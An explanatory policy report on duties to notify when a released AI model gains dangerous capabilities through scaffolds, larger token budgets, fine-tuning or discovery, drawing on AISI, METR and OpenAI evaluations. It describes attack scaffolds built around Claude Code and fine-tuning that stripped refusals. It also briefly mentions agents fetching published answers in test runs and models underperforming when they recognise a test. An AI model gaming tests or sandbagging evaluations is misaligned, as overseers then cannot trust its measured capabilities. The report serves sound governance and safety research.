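# Duties to notify when a released AI model gains a dangerous capability without a new training run

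## What it means for a released model to gain a capability

An artificial intelligence (AI) model can gain abilities after its release, even if its developer never trains a successor. This can happen when someone writes better instructions for it, connects it to new software, pays for more computing time, or trains it a little further on specialised examples. Most such gains are harmless or welcome, but some involve dangerous capabilities, meaning abilities that could materially help a person cause severe harm, such as attacking computer networks or making biological weapons. A duty to notify would require anyone who learns of a dangerous gain to tell a public authority within a set time. Whether existing law already requires this depends on whether its rules are triggered by a new model, a changed model, an accident or a discovery.

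### Training, testing and release

A modern AI model is essentially a very large file of numbers called weights. Each weight sets the strength of one connection in a network of simple computing units, and together the weights determine how the model turns an input, such as a question, into an output. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written by more than 100 independent experts, divides the making of an AI system into six stages. Developers first collect and clean data. In pre-training, they feed the model billions or trillions of examples while an algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce the model's errors, which takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. In post-training, they refine the model with smaller datasets and rewards for good answers. They then build the model into a product, release it, and continue to monitor and update it.

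Most tests for dangerous capabilities take place shortly before a model's release. Testers give the model tasks that a person intent on harm would need to accomplish, and count how often it succeeds. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, a paper from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes two simulated networks that AISI uses for this purpose. In one, the model attempts a 32-step attack on a corporate network; in the other, a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. Both attacks require the model to combine different skills over a long sequence of actions. Results like these help a developer decide whether to release a model and what protections to add.

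Today's models do not learn from the people who use them. Oxford Martin AIGI's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026), an essay from an AI governance group at Oxford, describes the usual order as train, freeze, evaluate, deploy. A chatbot that recalls a user's name has looked it up in stored text, and its weights have not changed. The essay warns about continual learning, in which weights would change during use, but considers this still some way off for leading models. It concludes that an evaluation of a frozen model remains valid until the developer's next update. This is true of the weights, but not always of what people can do with them, because people use weights as part of a larger system that can also change.

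### The weights and the system around them

The *International AI Safety Report* separates the model from the system: GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat interface, web access and other software. For the question of dangerous capabilities, a system has four parts worth keeping apart. There are the weights. There is the scaffold, which is software that lets the model plan, keep notes, use tools and work in repeated steps. There are the tools themselves, such as a web browser or a program for running code. And there are safeguards, which include filters on inputs and outputs as well as training that leads the model to refuse harmful requests. (That last safeguard sits inside the weights, which causes some trouble later.)

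Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *Frontier AI Regulation*, compare a model to a carpenter, whose overall abilities vary with the tools available. A test score therefore measures the model's weights together with a particular scaffold, set of tools and amount of inference compute, the computing power a model uses while it works on a task. On AISI's simulated networks, scores kept rising as testers allowed more inference compute.

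Control over the four parts is split between developers and users. A developer that offers its model as an online service holds the weights and can tighten the safeguards, but customers write their own scaffolds and need not show them to anyone. If the model is open-weight, anyone can download it, the developer cannot recall it, and users can remove its safeguards more easily.

### Three kinds of gain

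A post-release capability gain occurs when people become able to get a released model to do more than they could at release, without a large new training run. Writers on AI policy often use the term for three different events without distinguishing them.

In fine-tuning, a developer or customer changes a finished model's weights by training it further on a comparatively small set of examples, such as medical images. The *International AI Safety Report* puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars and cites one fine-tuning job reported to cost about $10,000.

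"Training run" here means the large, foundational one, so later training such as fine-tuning does not count as a new run. Regulators draw the line in much the same place. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) start a model's life at its "large pre-training run" and treat anything the same company does to it afterwards, including fine-tuning, as part of that life. If a different company modifies the model, the guidelines treat that company as the provider of a new model only if the change is significant, and their rough test is whether the modification used more than a third of the original training compute. For a model trained with 10^26 operations, that threshold is about 3.3 × 10^25, more than three times the amount at which EU law presumes a newly trained model to be among the most capable. *California SB 53 September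 2025* (2025), a law on developers of the largest models, similarly adds the computing power a developer spends on fine-tuning its own model to the original model's total.

Compute is a poor measure of how much a model has changed. *A Six-Dimensional Taxonomy of Post-Training Adaptation Techniques with Applications in AI Governance* (Afdideh, Seoane and Abtahi, 2026) sorts 48 ways of modifying a trained model and relays an objection by Hacker and Holweg that some techniques alter behaviour substantially while using almost no compute. It also notes that the EU's AI Act attaches consequences to fine-tuning without defining it technically. AISI concluded from its own testing that notable jumps "do not always require new model releases". A newer checkpoint, or saved version, of Anthropic's Mythos Preview had become the first model to complete the industrial control attack, succeeding in three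 of ten attempts.

System improvement does not change the model's weights. Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model capability gains*, distinguish gains from more inference compute, better scaffolds and tools, and restricted assets, such as classified data that the developer's own testers never had. They count narrow fine-tuning among the scaffold-and-tool gains, so their "non-model gains" include some changes to weights. Their main example is Big Sleep, a Google system that joined a language model to a code browser and a debugger and became the first such agent to find a previously unknown software flaw. People other than the developer can also build scaffolds, and anyone can copy one once its recipe is public. In the fall of 2025, a Chinese state-sponsored group built a complex attack scaffold around Anthropic's Claude Code.

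Even a change in the terms of service can give a released model a new capability. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) describes a hypothetical case in which a company raises its hourly limit on customer requests. Automated agents that used to stall a few minutes into each hour become usable, and hostile groups start running them.

But not every new scaffold matters. Goemans and colleagues say that most systems built on leading models do not extend what those models can do in any important way, and they concede that the famous demonstrations relied on models at or near the frontier. A weak model with an elaborate scaffold may still be a weak attacker. A duty to report every new tool would overwhelm the recipient with notices.

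Discovery changes only what people know about a model. The model already had the capability, but nobody had prompted it in the right way. The best-known case is the finding that language models solve problems much better when a user tells them to reason step by step. Anderljung and colleagues call such findings post-deployment enhancements, and quote Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, as saying that a developer has to put a model before a million people to find out some of what it can do. They also mention a user who, years after GPT-3's release, found a string of characters that made it malfunction. That was a flaw rather than a skill, but a skill could go unnoticed for just as long.

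System improvement and discovery overlap. A clever prompt is a discovery when one person types it, but it becomes part of a scaffold when a company builds it into a product. The argument that every scaffold only reveals what the weights could always do has some merit, but it doesn't help much with drafting a law. An investigator can look for a scaffold that someone built on a certain date, whereas a hidden ability leaves no such trace until somebody finds it.

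These differences matter legally because a duty must attach to an event and bind a person. With fine-tuning, the event is the alteration of the model file, and the person is whoever altered it. A regulator can then ask whether the change was large enough to trigger the duty. California, for example, requires a developer to publish a new report when it deploys a "substantially modified version" of a frontier model. A system improvement leaves the model file unchanged, so a rule about modified models may never apply, and whoever built the scaffold may have no connection to the developer. A discovery changes only what someone knows about the model, so a duty to report can only start from that knowledge.

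### Capability gains and safeguard failures

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to do what its developer trained it to refuse. It is easily confused with a discovery because the model already had the ability in both cases. In a discovery, someone elicits an ability that nobody had managed to elicit before, including testers who were trying, whereas a jailbreak gets past the developer's block on an ability the developer may already have known about. Goemans and colleagues therefore distinguish failing to elicit a capability, which means failing to get the model to show its best performance, from failing to mitigate one.

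A developer can usually tell a new capability from a safeguard failure by testing a copy of the model with its safeguards off, before and after the event. If the copy scores higher afterward, someone has found a way to make the model more capable. If its score hasn't changed but the public version now does what it used to refuse, the safeguards failed.

Fine-tuning can add an ability and weaken a model's refusals in a single job, because both depend on the same weights. Goemans and colleagues warn that a person who gets past the safeguards may then draw out abilities that the developer never saw.

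The distinction between a capability gain and a broken safeguard makes no practical difference to a potential victim, because either can put a dangerous ability in the hands of people who lacked it the day before. Governments may also restrict access directly. Kahn (2026) reported in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* that Anthropic shut off its two newest models entirely on 12 June 2026, after the US government barred it from giving foreigners access to them. But the distinction matters a good deal to whoever drafts a reporting rule. A rule that covers only capability gains would miss a jailbreak that opens a known ability to everyone, and one that covers only broken safeguards would miss a better scaffold for a task the model never refused.

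### Three kinds of report

A periodic report is due on fixed dates, whether or not anything has happened. Under SB 53, the largest developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from the internal use of their models every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they set.

Developers must file an incident report when something has gone wrong. The same law gives them 15 days from discovery to report a "critical safety incident", which includes harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized and a theft of weights that leads to death or injury. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours.

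The duty to make a capability notification arises when someone discovers a dangerous capability, whether or not anyone has used it. The fact that creates a duty is its trigger, and the time allowed for notifying is the reporting clock. European law requires a similar-looking notice within two weeks, but its trigger is the amount of computing power used in training, as the European Commission's *General FAQ* explains.

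### An invented example

In a hypothetical case, a developer releases a model in January. Before the release, testers had it attack a simulated corporate network much like AISI's, and it completed the whole attack in 10% of attempts. On 1 July someone runs the same test with a new scaffold, and the model succeeds in 60% of attempts. Its weights have not changed since January. Nobody has attacked a real network or come to harm.

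On the test, an attacker who needed ten tries on average now needs fewer than two. The *International AI Safety Report* cautions that test results do not reliably predict real-world risk, so the success rate against real companies may not be 60%. The result could also be partly luck if the testers made few attempts. AISI says the samples in its own cyber tests are too small to measure true success rates precisely. With only ten attempts without the scaffold and ten with it, chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as one success versus six, in either direction, about 6 times in 100. The rest of this example assumes that the testers ran enough attempts to rule out luck.

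The developer has not trained or released a new model, and it has no incident to report. It might mention the jump in its next scheduled periodic report, if the form covers released models. An incident report would be due only after something had gone wrong, such as an attacker using the scaffold on a real network. A capability notification would be due because of the 60% itself, and the deadline would run from 1 July or soon after.

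## How a model becomes more capable without a new training run

In the invented example, a new scaffold raised a model's success rate from 10% to 60%. Jumps that large are rare in tests of current models, and one of the few on record came from connecting a scaffold to the test properly. The more dependable gains in 2026 come from paying for a model to work longer, which often lets it solve harder problems with no change to the model or scaffold.

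Most of the techniques were already known by 2023, when *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues) sorted them into five categories: tools, prompting, scaffolding, solution choice (generating several answers and picking one) and data (producing better examples for fine-tuning). The paper had no separate category for letting a model run for longer.

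### Prompts, tools and scaffolds

Prompting changes only the text given to the model. A user can put a few solved examples before the question (few-shot prompting) or tell the model to reason step by step (chain of thought). A language model writes one token at a time (a token is a short piece of text, often a single word) and does a limited amount of computation for each. Writing out the steps to a hard problem gives it more computation than a short answer would, and lets it build on what it has already written. Chain of thought needs no training, but Davidson and colleagues estimate that it makes an answer up to ten times as expensive. Developers now train their leading models to reason this way unprompted, so asking for it in a prompt adds little.

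A prompt can still help a good deal when it responds to a failure. In *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) gave an open-weight model capture-the-flag exercises, which require extracting hidden text from a deliberately flawed program. After each failed attempt, the model read the record of what it had done and rewrote its own instructions for the next one. This took one extra model call per attempt, and the model solved more exercises than when it simply tried again.

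Tools give a model abilities and information that its weights lack. A calculator gives exact arithmetic, a browser gives facts that were not in the training data, and a terminal lets the model run its code and see whether it works. Toolformer, an early example, was a small model fine-tuned to use a calculator, a search engine and three other tools. It beat the much larger GPT-3 on arithmetic and questions of fact, but its translation tool did not significantly improve its translations. Current models are already trained to call tools, so connecting another usually takes ordinary programming and no further training.

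A scaffold organises a model's work on a task. *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026), by the evaluation organisation METR, compares METR's two general scaffolds, ReAct and Triframe, with commercial ones. ReAct, the simpler of the two, runs the model in a loop in which it acts, receives the result and acts again. In Triframe, one copy of the model gives advice before each step, several copies propose actions, and others rate the proposals so that only the best one is carried out.

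A scaffold, also called a harness, matters most when the job is too long for the model's context window, the limited amount of text it can take in at once. *Same Model, Different Harness* (Lewis, 2026) compared two versions of a scaffold on 169 programming tasks, using the same model. One version gave the model the whole conversation so far. The other shortened old tool results as the window filled up and stepped in when the model stalled or repeated itself. The model completed 43 tasks with the first version and 72 with the second. But Lewis had set the window at about 20,000 tokens, a tenth of the smallest window among the leading models in a recent AISI study. A model with a larger window would probably gain less.

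Building a scaffold takes work, and running it can use a lot of tokens. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (2026) cites a comparison in which Claude Opus 4.5 scored 52.1% in one scaffold and 57.8% in another. The lower-scoring scaffold used 65 times as many input tokens.

### Repeated attempts, longer runs and teams of agents

Anyone can run a model more than once. If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)^k. With its old scaffold and 10% success rate, the invented model would have about a 65% chance of getting through the simulated network at least once in ten attempts, which is higher than its chance in a single attempt with the new scaffold.

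A model tends to repeat its mistakes, so its attempts are not fully independent, and Wei and colleagues found that each further attempt added less. Someone also has to recognise the good answer. In hacking this is often easy, since an intruder can see whether the break-in worked. Elsewhere, people submit the model's most common answer, or train a second model, called a verifier, to rate the candidates. In *Agentic World Modeling for Agent Test-time Scaling without Environment Replica* (2026), GPT-5.4 rehearsed each task up to 16 times in a simulation and carried out only the highest-rated version. Going from one rehearsal to 16 raised its success rate from 52% to 79% on one benchmark (a standard set of test tasks), but only from 52% to 65% on another.

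A longer run allows the model more tokens, steps or time in a single attempt, so it can explore, test what it has written and undo its mistakes. The scaffold has to keep the growing record of the attempt inside the context window, usually by having the model summarise its earlier work. In *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, published in March 2026, AISI let models use up to 50 million tokens per attempt. The average run cost about $10 and the most expensive less than $60.

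Several agents can also work at once. In the simplest arrangement, each makes its own attempt without communicating with the others. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, an AISI paper (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), compared one long attempt with several shorter ones using the same total number of tokens. Splitting the tokens worked best on questions that a model answers from knowledge and reasoning alone, and worst on tasks where each action changes the computer the model is working on, because every new attempt has to start over.

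A team of agents can divide a job into planning, doing and checking, but the evidence on whether this helps is mixed. Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, found that a three-role team beat a single agent on harder questions when all the roles ran on an Anthropic model, but not when they ran on a Google or OpenAI model. Teams can also use a lot of compute. Davidson and colleagues estimate that one agent design, which searches a tree of possible actions, used about 80 times as much compute as answering directly.

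### Fine-tuning

Fine-tuning works when a model has most of the necessary knowledge but little practice in using it. It can also teach the model to use a tool or to stop refusing requests. Most of the cost is upfront, and a fine-tuned model usually costs no more to run than the original.

Fine-tuning on very little data can make a model more capable. Wei and colleagues fine-tuned their model on 33 records of its own successful attempts, and it did better on exercises it had not seen. But one way of improving a model can reduce the gain from another. After more passes over the same records, the model's answers became less varied, and repeated attempts then helped less.

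Wei and colleagues also compared five routes: repeated attempts, longer runs, rewritten prompts, fine-tuning and automatic redesign of the scaffold. Each had a budget of eight hours on one high-end chip, or less than $36. The model initially solved 58% of the exercises in a single attempt. Rewriting the prompt worked best, raising the score by more than 40%, to above 81%. Some of this gain comes from extra tries, because the higher score counts an exercise as solved if any attempt succeeds. The exercises also came from a competition for high school students. Even so, the study shows that an attacker may need little money to get well past a published test score.

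### Compute-equivalent gain

A ten-point gain on a mathematics test is hard to compare with a ten-point gain on a hacking test, so Davidson and colleagues introduced a common unit, the compute-equivalent gain. When a technique raises a model's score, the compute-equivalent gain is the compute a developer would need to train a model that reaches the higher score without the technique, divided by the compute used to train the original model.

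Davidson and colleagues estimate that Toolformer, a language model fine-tuned to use tools, took about 1.5 × 10^22 operations to train, compared with 3.1 × 10^23 for GPT-3. Toolformer still outscored GPT-3 on several benchmarks. A model without tools would have needed more than GPT-3's compute to match it on those benchmarks, so the fine-tuning improved performance there as much as multiplying training compute by more than about 20. The fine-tuning took roughly 10^19 operations, less than a thousandth of the original training.

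Often no model without the improvement scores the same as the model with it, so researchers have to interpolate to estimate how much extra training compute would produce the same gain. In one mathematics study, a better way of training the verifier added 8 percentage points. With the old kind of verifier, using a model with about 200 times the training compute raised the score by 20 points, from 52% to 72%. If multiplying compute by the same factor always adds the same number of points, the 8-point gain is equivalent to using 200^(8/20), or about 8, times the training compute.

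Some of their other estimates, with running costs as a multiple of the cost of a plain answer:

| Technique | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time cost, as a share of training compute | Running cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few-shot prompting | more than 26 on one language benchmark, lower on others | none | 5 to 50 times |
| Chain of thought | more than 9 on many benchmarks | none | 10 times |
| Tree-searching agent | more than 10 on a coding benchmark | none | about 80 times |
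| Verifier choosing among 100 answers | more than 26 on a mathematics benchmark | about 0.05% | 200 times |
| Fine-tuning on carefully cleaned scientific text | about 5 in science, more than 67 in mathematics | about 10% | unchanged |

Epoch AI's summary of the same title, *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, reports the figure that people usually quote, gains equivalent to 5 to 20 times the training compute at less than 1% of the cost. It later gives a typical range of 5 to 30 times, and puts one-time costs below 10% of the cost of pre-training in every case and often below 0.1%.

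These numbers should be treated with caution, because Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments of their own and took results from papers whose authors had reason to pick benchmarks that made their techniques look good. The measure is also unreliable when extra training barely improves performance on a test, because the gain from almost any technique then looks enormous. One estimate, for the scientific-text model combined with voting, was 1.2 million, and the researchers say that some of these figures seem implausibly high. For many agents they could not calculate a gain, because a bare model cannot do the task and there is nothing to compare with.

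A model with a 20-fold gain from tools and a 9-fold gain from prompting has probably not gained 180-fold. Davidson and colleagues suspect that returns diminish strongly when techniques serve the same task. A regulator also cannot infer a gain in hacking ability from a gain on a trivia test. The survey showed that cheap improvements can be large on models from 2023 and earlier, but it did not establish how much a model can still gain once its developer has tuned it well.

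### How much a better scaffold adds

METR tested this in March 2024. It gave agents built on GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 a set of 195 moderately easy tasks in 12 families, including programming, repairing servers and answering hard questions, with up to 500,000 tokens for each task. METR improved the GPT-4 agents in stages. The pre-trained GPT-4 model, in a basic scaffold, succeeded on 5% of the tasks. The June 2023 version, which OpenAI had post-trained, succeeded on 30% in the same scaffold. That gain was about as large as the difference between GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 in METR's best scaffold.

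METR's own additions had a smaller effect. METR added better prompts, more tools and a rating model, trained on 8,947 human judgments, that chose among eight possible actions at every step. The success rate rose from 30% to 38%, but the difference was not statistically significant. Two popular public scaffolds performed worse than METR's basic scaffold. METR tentatively concluded that it is hard to make an agent dramatically more capable once the developer has competently fine-tuned the underlying model to act as an agent.

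Not all of the experiment's 25-point gain came after release, because OpenAI did much of its post-training before it launched GPT-4. METR also could not work on the weights directly, and its tasks were not dangerous. METR still expected "substantial headroom to remain".

Tests on newer models have mostly given similar results. METR's 2026 comparison measured time horizon, the length of task that a model can complete with a given reliability, based on how long a skilled person would need. Commercial scaffolds that companies had tuned for their own models did no better than METR's general ones. In repeated resampling of the results, Claude Code outperformed METR's scaffold for Opus 4.5 in 50.7% of samples, and Codex did so for GPT-5 in 14.5%.

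The most careful comparison of scaffolds is *What Does a Harness Buy?* by Liu and Han (2026), who noticed that earlier studies had rarely checked how much a score changes when the same setup is run again. They ran seven models in three scaffolds on real software repairs, then reran many of the same combinations. On the 45 hardest tasks, changing the scaffold altered the outcome of about 13% of tasks, and so did rerunning the same combination. On a larger set of 445 tasks, they could rule out a difference of more than 5 points between scaffolds in eight of twelve comparisons. Claude Opus 5.5, the strongest model in all three scaffolds, solved between 36 and 38 of the 45 hard tasks in each.

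There were exceptions. One scaffold trailed by 8 to 9 points with one model, apparently because it did not let the model continue after a response hit the length limit. With a different model, the same scaffold led another by 14 points. Liu and Han also cite the jump mentioned at the start of this section, in which a scaffold scored 19.1% on a test when researchers connected it with a minimal adapter and 73.4% when they used a full one. A regulator who received a report of that jump would want to know which kind of gain it was.

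*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) tested three models in three scaffolds on 642 programming tasks. The choice of scaffold explained 0.3% of the variation in success, compared with 2.7% for the choice of model and 32% for the task. In *Benchmarks as Software* (2026), giving agents more time closed most of the gap between two scaffolds, so the better one was mainly faster.

Starace's experiment is the main evidence on the other side. It tested five models in three scaffolds on assistant tasks such as searching the web and reading files, with predictions fixed in advance. The results contradicted the prediction that more capable models would depend less on their scaffold. On the harder tasks, the choice of scaffold changed Claude Opus 4.7's score by 28 points if attempts spoiled by a software defect are excluded, or by 14 if they are counted as failures. The models also ran with reasoning mode switched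 off, and the baseline scaffold had somewhat different tools from the other two. These problems weaken the result but don't refute it. *SciWorkBench* (2026) also found that the same scaffold helped some models and hurt others on scientific work.

A better general-purpose scaffold now typically adds a few points to a leading model's score on ordinary programming tasks, though particular pairings of model and scaffold occasionally give surprising results. None of these studies measured what a skilled team gains by building a scaffold for one dangerous job, as Google did with Big Sleep. A reporting duty would most need to cover that case, and the evidence on it is still a handful of examples.

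### How much a larger budget adds

Inference compute shows the opposite trend, with newer models having more to gain from it. In its March 2026 study with the security company Irregular, AISI found that recent models could make use of 10 to 50 times the token budgets common in the field. About 8% of AISI's tasks were solved only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. On AISI's two simulated networks, going from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved results by up to 59%, and AISI noted that this required no particular technical skill from the operator.

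AISI's *More compute, more capability* (July 2026) measures these gains as time horizons, defined here as the length of cyber task at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. The leading models' horizon rose from roughly 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens per task to about 14 hours with 50 million, with no change to the weights. Among models from the previous year, the upward trend in horizons was also about 60% steeper with the larger budget.

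How much a larger token budget helps depends heavily on the kind of work. McFadyen and colleagues gave six models, released between May 2025 and March 2026, far larger budgets than published tests normally allow. On very hard mathematics problems, going from 1 million to 10 million tokens raised scores by about 12 points on average, but results varied widely and there were only 12 problems. On expert-level questions from many fields, going from 64,000 to 5 million tokens also raised scores by about 12 points. On medical conversations, raising the budget to more than 600 times the usual amount added 0.3 points.

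The two AISI publications report different gains on software tasks because they start from different token budgets. In the July briefing, performance rises by about 25% between 1 million and 10 million tokens. McFadyen and colleagues found gains of about one point or less, but they started at the upper end of what testers already use, 7.3 million tokens on one benchmark and 16 million on the other. By then a model has already made most of the gains that a longer run can produce. Whether a developer's pre-release test missed anything therefore depends on the token budget it used.

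### Fine-tuning for dangerous tasks

OpenAI has published the most thorough test of fine-tuning in dangerous domains. Before it released its open-weight model gpt-oss in August 2025, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, simulated an attacker with technical expertise and a compute budget in the millions of dollars. They trained one version to be as capable as possible in biology and another in hacking, then compared both with the original model and with OpenAI's closed model o3.

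Scores on many biology tests rose substantially. Part of the rise came from the model no longer refusing to answer, which is a safeguard failure rather than a new ability, and part came from better answers. The model was still worse than human experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols. The training barely improved hacking performance. Scores on professional-level exercises rose slightly, within the margin of error, and no version got through any of the simulated networks without hints. Other methods of eliciting capability, including choosing among several proposed actions, added at most four points.

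Wallace and colleagues attribute the contrast to the model's history. It had never refused the hacking tasks, so there were no refusals to remove. It had already been trained extensively as an agent, and it failed mostly for general reasons, such as managing its time badly and giving up too early, which training on hacking did not fix. Both fine-tuned versions performed below o3 overall. According to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), OpenAI's safety advisory group concluded that the model did not reach the "High" capability threshold in either domain.

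OpenAI was testing a product it wanted to release, although its methods were stronger than most outsiders could manage. Wallace and colleagues admit that their training sets were small and their scaffolds simple. Wei and colleagues got a clear gain from fine-tuning on hacking exercises with a tiny fraction of the money, but they used an older, weaker model and much easier exercises. Fine-tuning seems to add the most where the developer has trained the model least, or has deliberately trained it to hold back.

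### Sudden and gradual gains

Gains from inference compute are gradual on average. AISI found that each doubling of the token budget added about the same number of points. In its illustration, a model succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% with 50 million. The budget doubles a little over four and a half times, so each doubling adds about 5 points. If a developer had set its capability threshold at 20%, the model would cross it at about 14 million tokens. No release would mark the crossing. The model's success rate at a given budget stays the same, but more users can afford larger budgets as prices fall.

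The same process can look abrupt on a single task. No model that AISI tested completed the 32-step attack on the corporate network until it was allowed at least 30 million tokens. An evaluator who stopped at 20 million would have recorded no complete attack, even from a model that might have completed one with 40 million.

Scaffolds, prompts and fine-tuned weights become available on a specific date, when somebody publishes or sells them, and everyone with access gets any capability gain at once. Most of these releases change little. Popular scaffolds have more than two releases a day, according to Liu and Han, who also cite a study of 35 consecutive releases of one scaffold. Across those releases, with the model held fixed, scores did not rise significantly, while token use nearly doubled.

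### From test scores to real targets

A test usually lets a model start again from a clean copy, but a real network may lock an account or raise an alarm after a few failures. Wei and colleagues studied these two situations separately and found that small budgets produced larger gains when the attacker could start again. Wallace and colleagues estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts per exercise to reach a 75% success rate on professional-level hacking exercises. Someone searching public code for flaws in private could make that many attempts, but someone trying to stay unnoticed on a live system probably could not.

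Many tests also give the model feedback on whether its answer is correct. McFadyen and colleagues found that repeated submissions on the expert-level questions added 25 points when the model got this feedback after each one, and 9 points when it did not. Hackers often get similar feedback from their target. A person attempting dangerous biology would get it slowly or not at all, and Wallace and colleagues found that voting among the model's repeated answers to biology questions brought no improvement. The evidence so far therefore suggests that a larger token budget is more worrying for hacking than for biology.

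Some apparent gains in capability are not real. When Liu and Han first let their agents use the web, the agents fetched the published solution in 71% of the runs with two families of models, and Liu and Han had to discard those runs. Anyone comparing a scaffold with web access to one without it could have mistaken this for a jump in programming ability. In *MLS-Bench* (2026), a test of how well AI systems improve machine-learning methods, agents with more compute sometimes improved only on the cases they could see.

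Tests can also miss gains that matter in practice. METR points out that people mostly use Claude Code and Codex interactively, checking the work as it goes, while its tests run the agent without human help. A hacker who redirects a stuck agent may get more out of the same weights than these automated scores suggest.

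## How a developer finds out that a capability has changed

A duty to report a new capability has no effect until someone discovers the capability. Before release, a developer looks for capabilities with planned tests, but after release the person who discovers a new one may be a customer, an academic or a criminal, and the developer may hear about it late or not at all.

### What a low score proves

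A model that breaks into a simulated network during a test has shown that it can, but one that fails might still succeed with a different prompt, scaffold, set of tools or token budget. The elicitation gap is the difference between a test result and the best result that a skilled, determined person could get from the same weights. Nobody knows the best possible result, so testers can't measure the whole gap. If they find a method that scores higher, they can conclude only that the gap was at least as large as the improvement. AISI's results with larger token budgets suggest that the gap can be very large.

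OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* in May 2026 to explain how it complies with Californian and European law. The framework treats a single round of elicitation as a lower bound on what a model can do in real use, because scaffolds and elicitation methods keep improving. The bound applies only to the task tested, though, and many of OpenAI's tests use proxy tasks that are easier to score than real harm. The company notes that a model can pass these tests without having reached the dangerous level they stand for.

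Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which covers Google DeepMind's models, says that other people may put much more effort into drawing out a dangerous capability than Google puts into assessing the risk. Google's assessment may therefore miss capabilities that others later find. The exception is AI research, where Google does not expect any outside group to try much harder than its own staff.

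Sometimes a capability seems to have changed because earlier tests underestimated it. In an October 2024 entry in its public log of policy changes, Anthropic (2026) admitted that some of its tests had lacked basic techniques such as chain-of-thought prompting, or generating several answers and keeping the best. Both were well known by then and easy to add. Anthropic thought it was unlikely to have missed much. A model may also perform below its ability in a test, for instance if it recognises that it is being tested.

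### Safety margins

Developers try to allow for later gains in capability by acting before a model reaches the level that worries them. Suppose a developer decides that a model needs extra safeguards once it completes a simulated network attack in 50% of attempts. People will find ways to raise the model's success rate later, so the developer sets a 20-point margin and adds the safeguards to any model that scores 30% or more. A new model scores 29% with 2.5 million tokens per attempt, and the developer releases it without the extra safeguards.

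Suppose also that each doubling of the token budget adds 5 points, as in AISI's illustration. A customer who pays for 10 million tokens has doubled the budget twice and gets about 39%, so the margin holds. A customer who pays for 50 million has doubled it a little over four times and gets about 51%, so the margin fails and the model is past the threshold without the safeguards. Smaller gains can also add up. With 10 million tokens and a scaffold worth another 12 points, the first customer would reach 51%.

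This margin would also have failed for the model in the earlier invented example, whose score jumped from 10% to 60% on 1 July. Its January score was 20 points below the developer's cut-off, which gave nobody a reason to watch it closely.

Anthropic used to express its margin in training compute. The first version of its policy, in September 2023, called for tests that would catch a model while its effective compute (training compute adjusted for better training methods) was still a factor of six below the dangerous level. That buffer would cover a scaffold and a fine-tuning method that were each equivalent to doubling effective compute, even if the two gains multiplied to four, but not a gain as large as the one Davidson and colleagues calculated for Toolformer. However, estimates from such old models don't prove that six was too small for the models Anthropic was selling.

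Anthropic conceded in the same log entry that it had not designed its tests in one domain to establish the sixfold margin, and that its techniques could not predict such a margin with confidence. According to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the October 2024 version dropped the sixfold margin and instead required testers to match the effort they expected from potential adversaries and to estimate informally how further research would change the results.

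Google sets alert thresholds slightly below its capability thresholds in case a model crosses a capability threshold before the next full assessment. It does not publish how far below. It also tries to test with the scaffolds and inference compute that other people are likely to use, which measures in advance part of the capability these could add. If a model reaches an alert threshold but Google judges that it is still far from the dangerous level, Google may move the alert threshold. That is reasonable if the threshold was in the wrong place, but outsiders can't tell whether Google is correcting the threshold or reducing its safety margin.

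### Channels of discovery

Scheduled retests are the most orderly way to find out. If testers repeat an old test on unchanged weights with the old scaffold and budget, they will get the same score, apart from chance variation. To detect a gain, they must use the prompts, tools and budgets that have become available since the last test, which take time to prepare. Anthropic's policy originally required tests every three months. Staff finished one round three days late because they were improving their elicitation. Anthropic then extended the interval to six months because it had found that the shorter one led teams to favor frequent tests over thorough ones. A longer interval makes a retest more likely to find a gain, but users may have had access to the new capability for months by then.

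A developer can also test a model whenever it makes a change itself, such as giving the model a browser or letting customers fine-tune it. This is the easiest kind of gain to catch early, because the developer knows when the change will happen. OpenAI says it may need to update a model's risk report if new integrations into its own systems materially increase risk. OpenAI can't do the same for every customer's scaffold, which it may never see.

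Monitoring shows the developer some of what customers do. OpenAI uses automated classifiers, human review and investigations. In 2024, Anthropic described a design in which a small model scans conversations and passes suspicious ones to a stronger model. Developers build these systems to catch misuse, so they may well expose an attacker who has made a model more dangerous with a private scaffold, whereas a scheduled test would probably miss the change. They are less likely to detect a new ability when the user's requests look innocent. The developer can't monitor an open-weight model running on other people's machines.

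Outside researchers, such as Wei and colleagues, have found several of the recorded capability gains. They choose their own methods and have no product to launch, but they may publish months after the experiment and may not think to tell the developer first. Shared tests make their results easier to compare. One is CryptanalysisBench, a collection of ciphers that Anthropic built with academics at ETH Zurich, Tel Aviv University and TU Berlin so that others could measure how well models break codes. If an old model's score on such a test suddenly rises, anyone following the results can see it.

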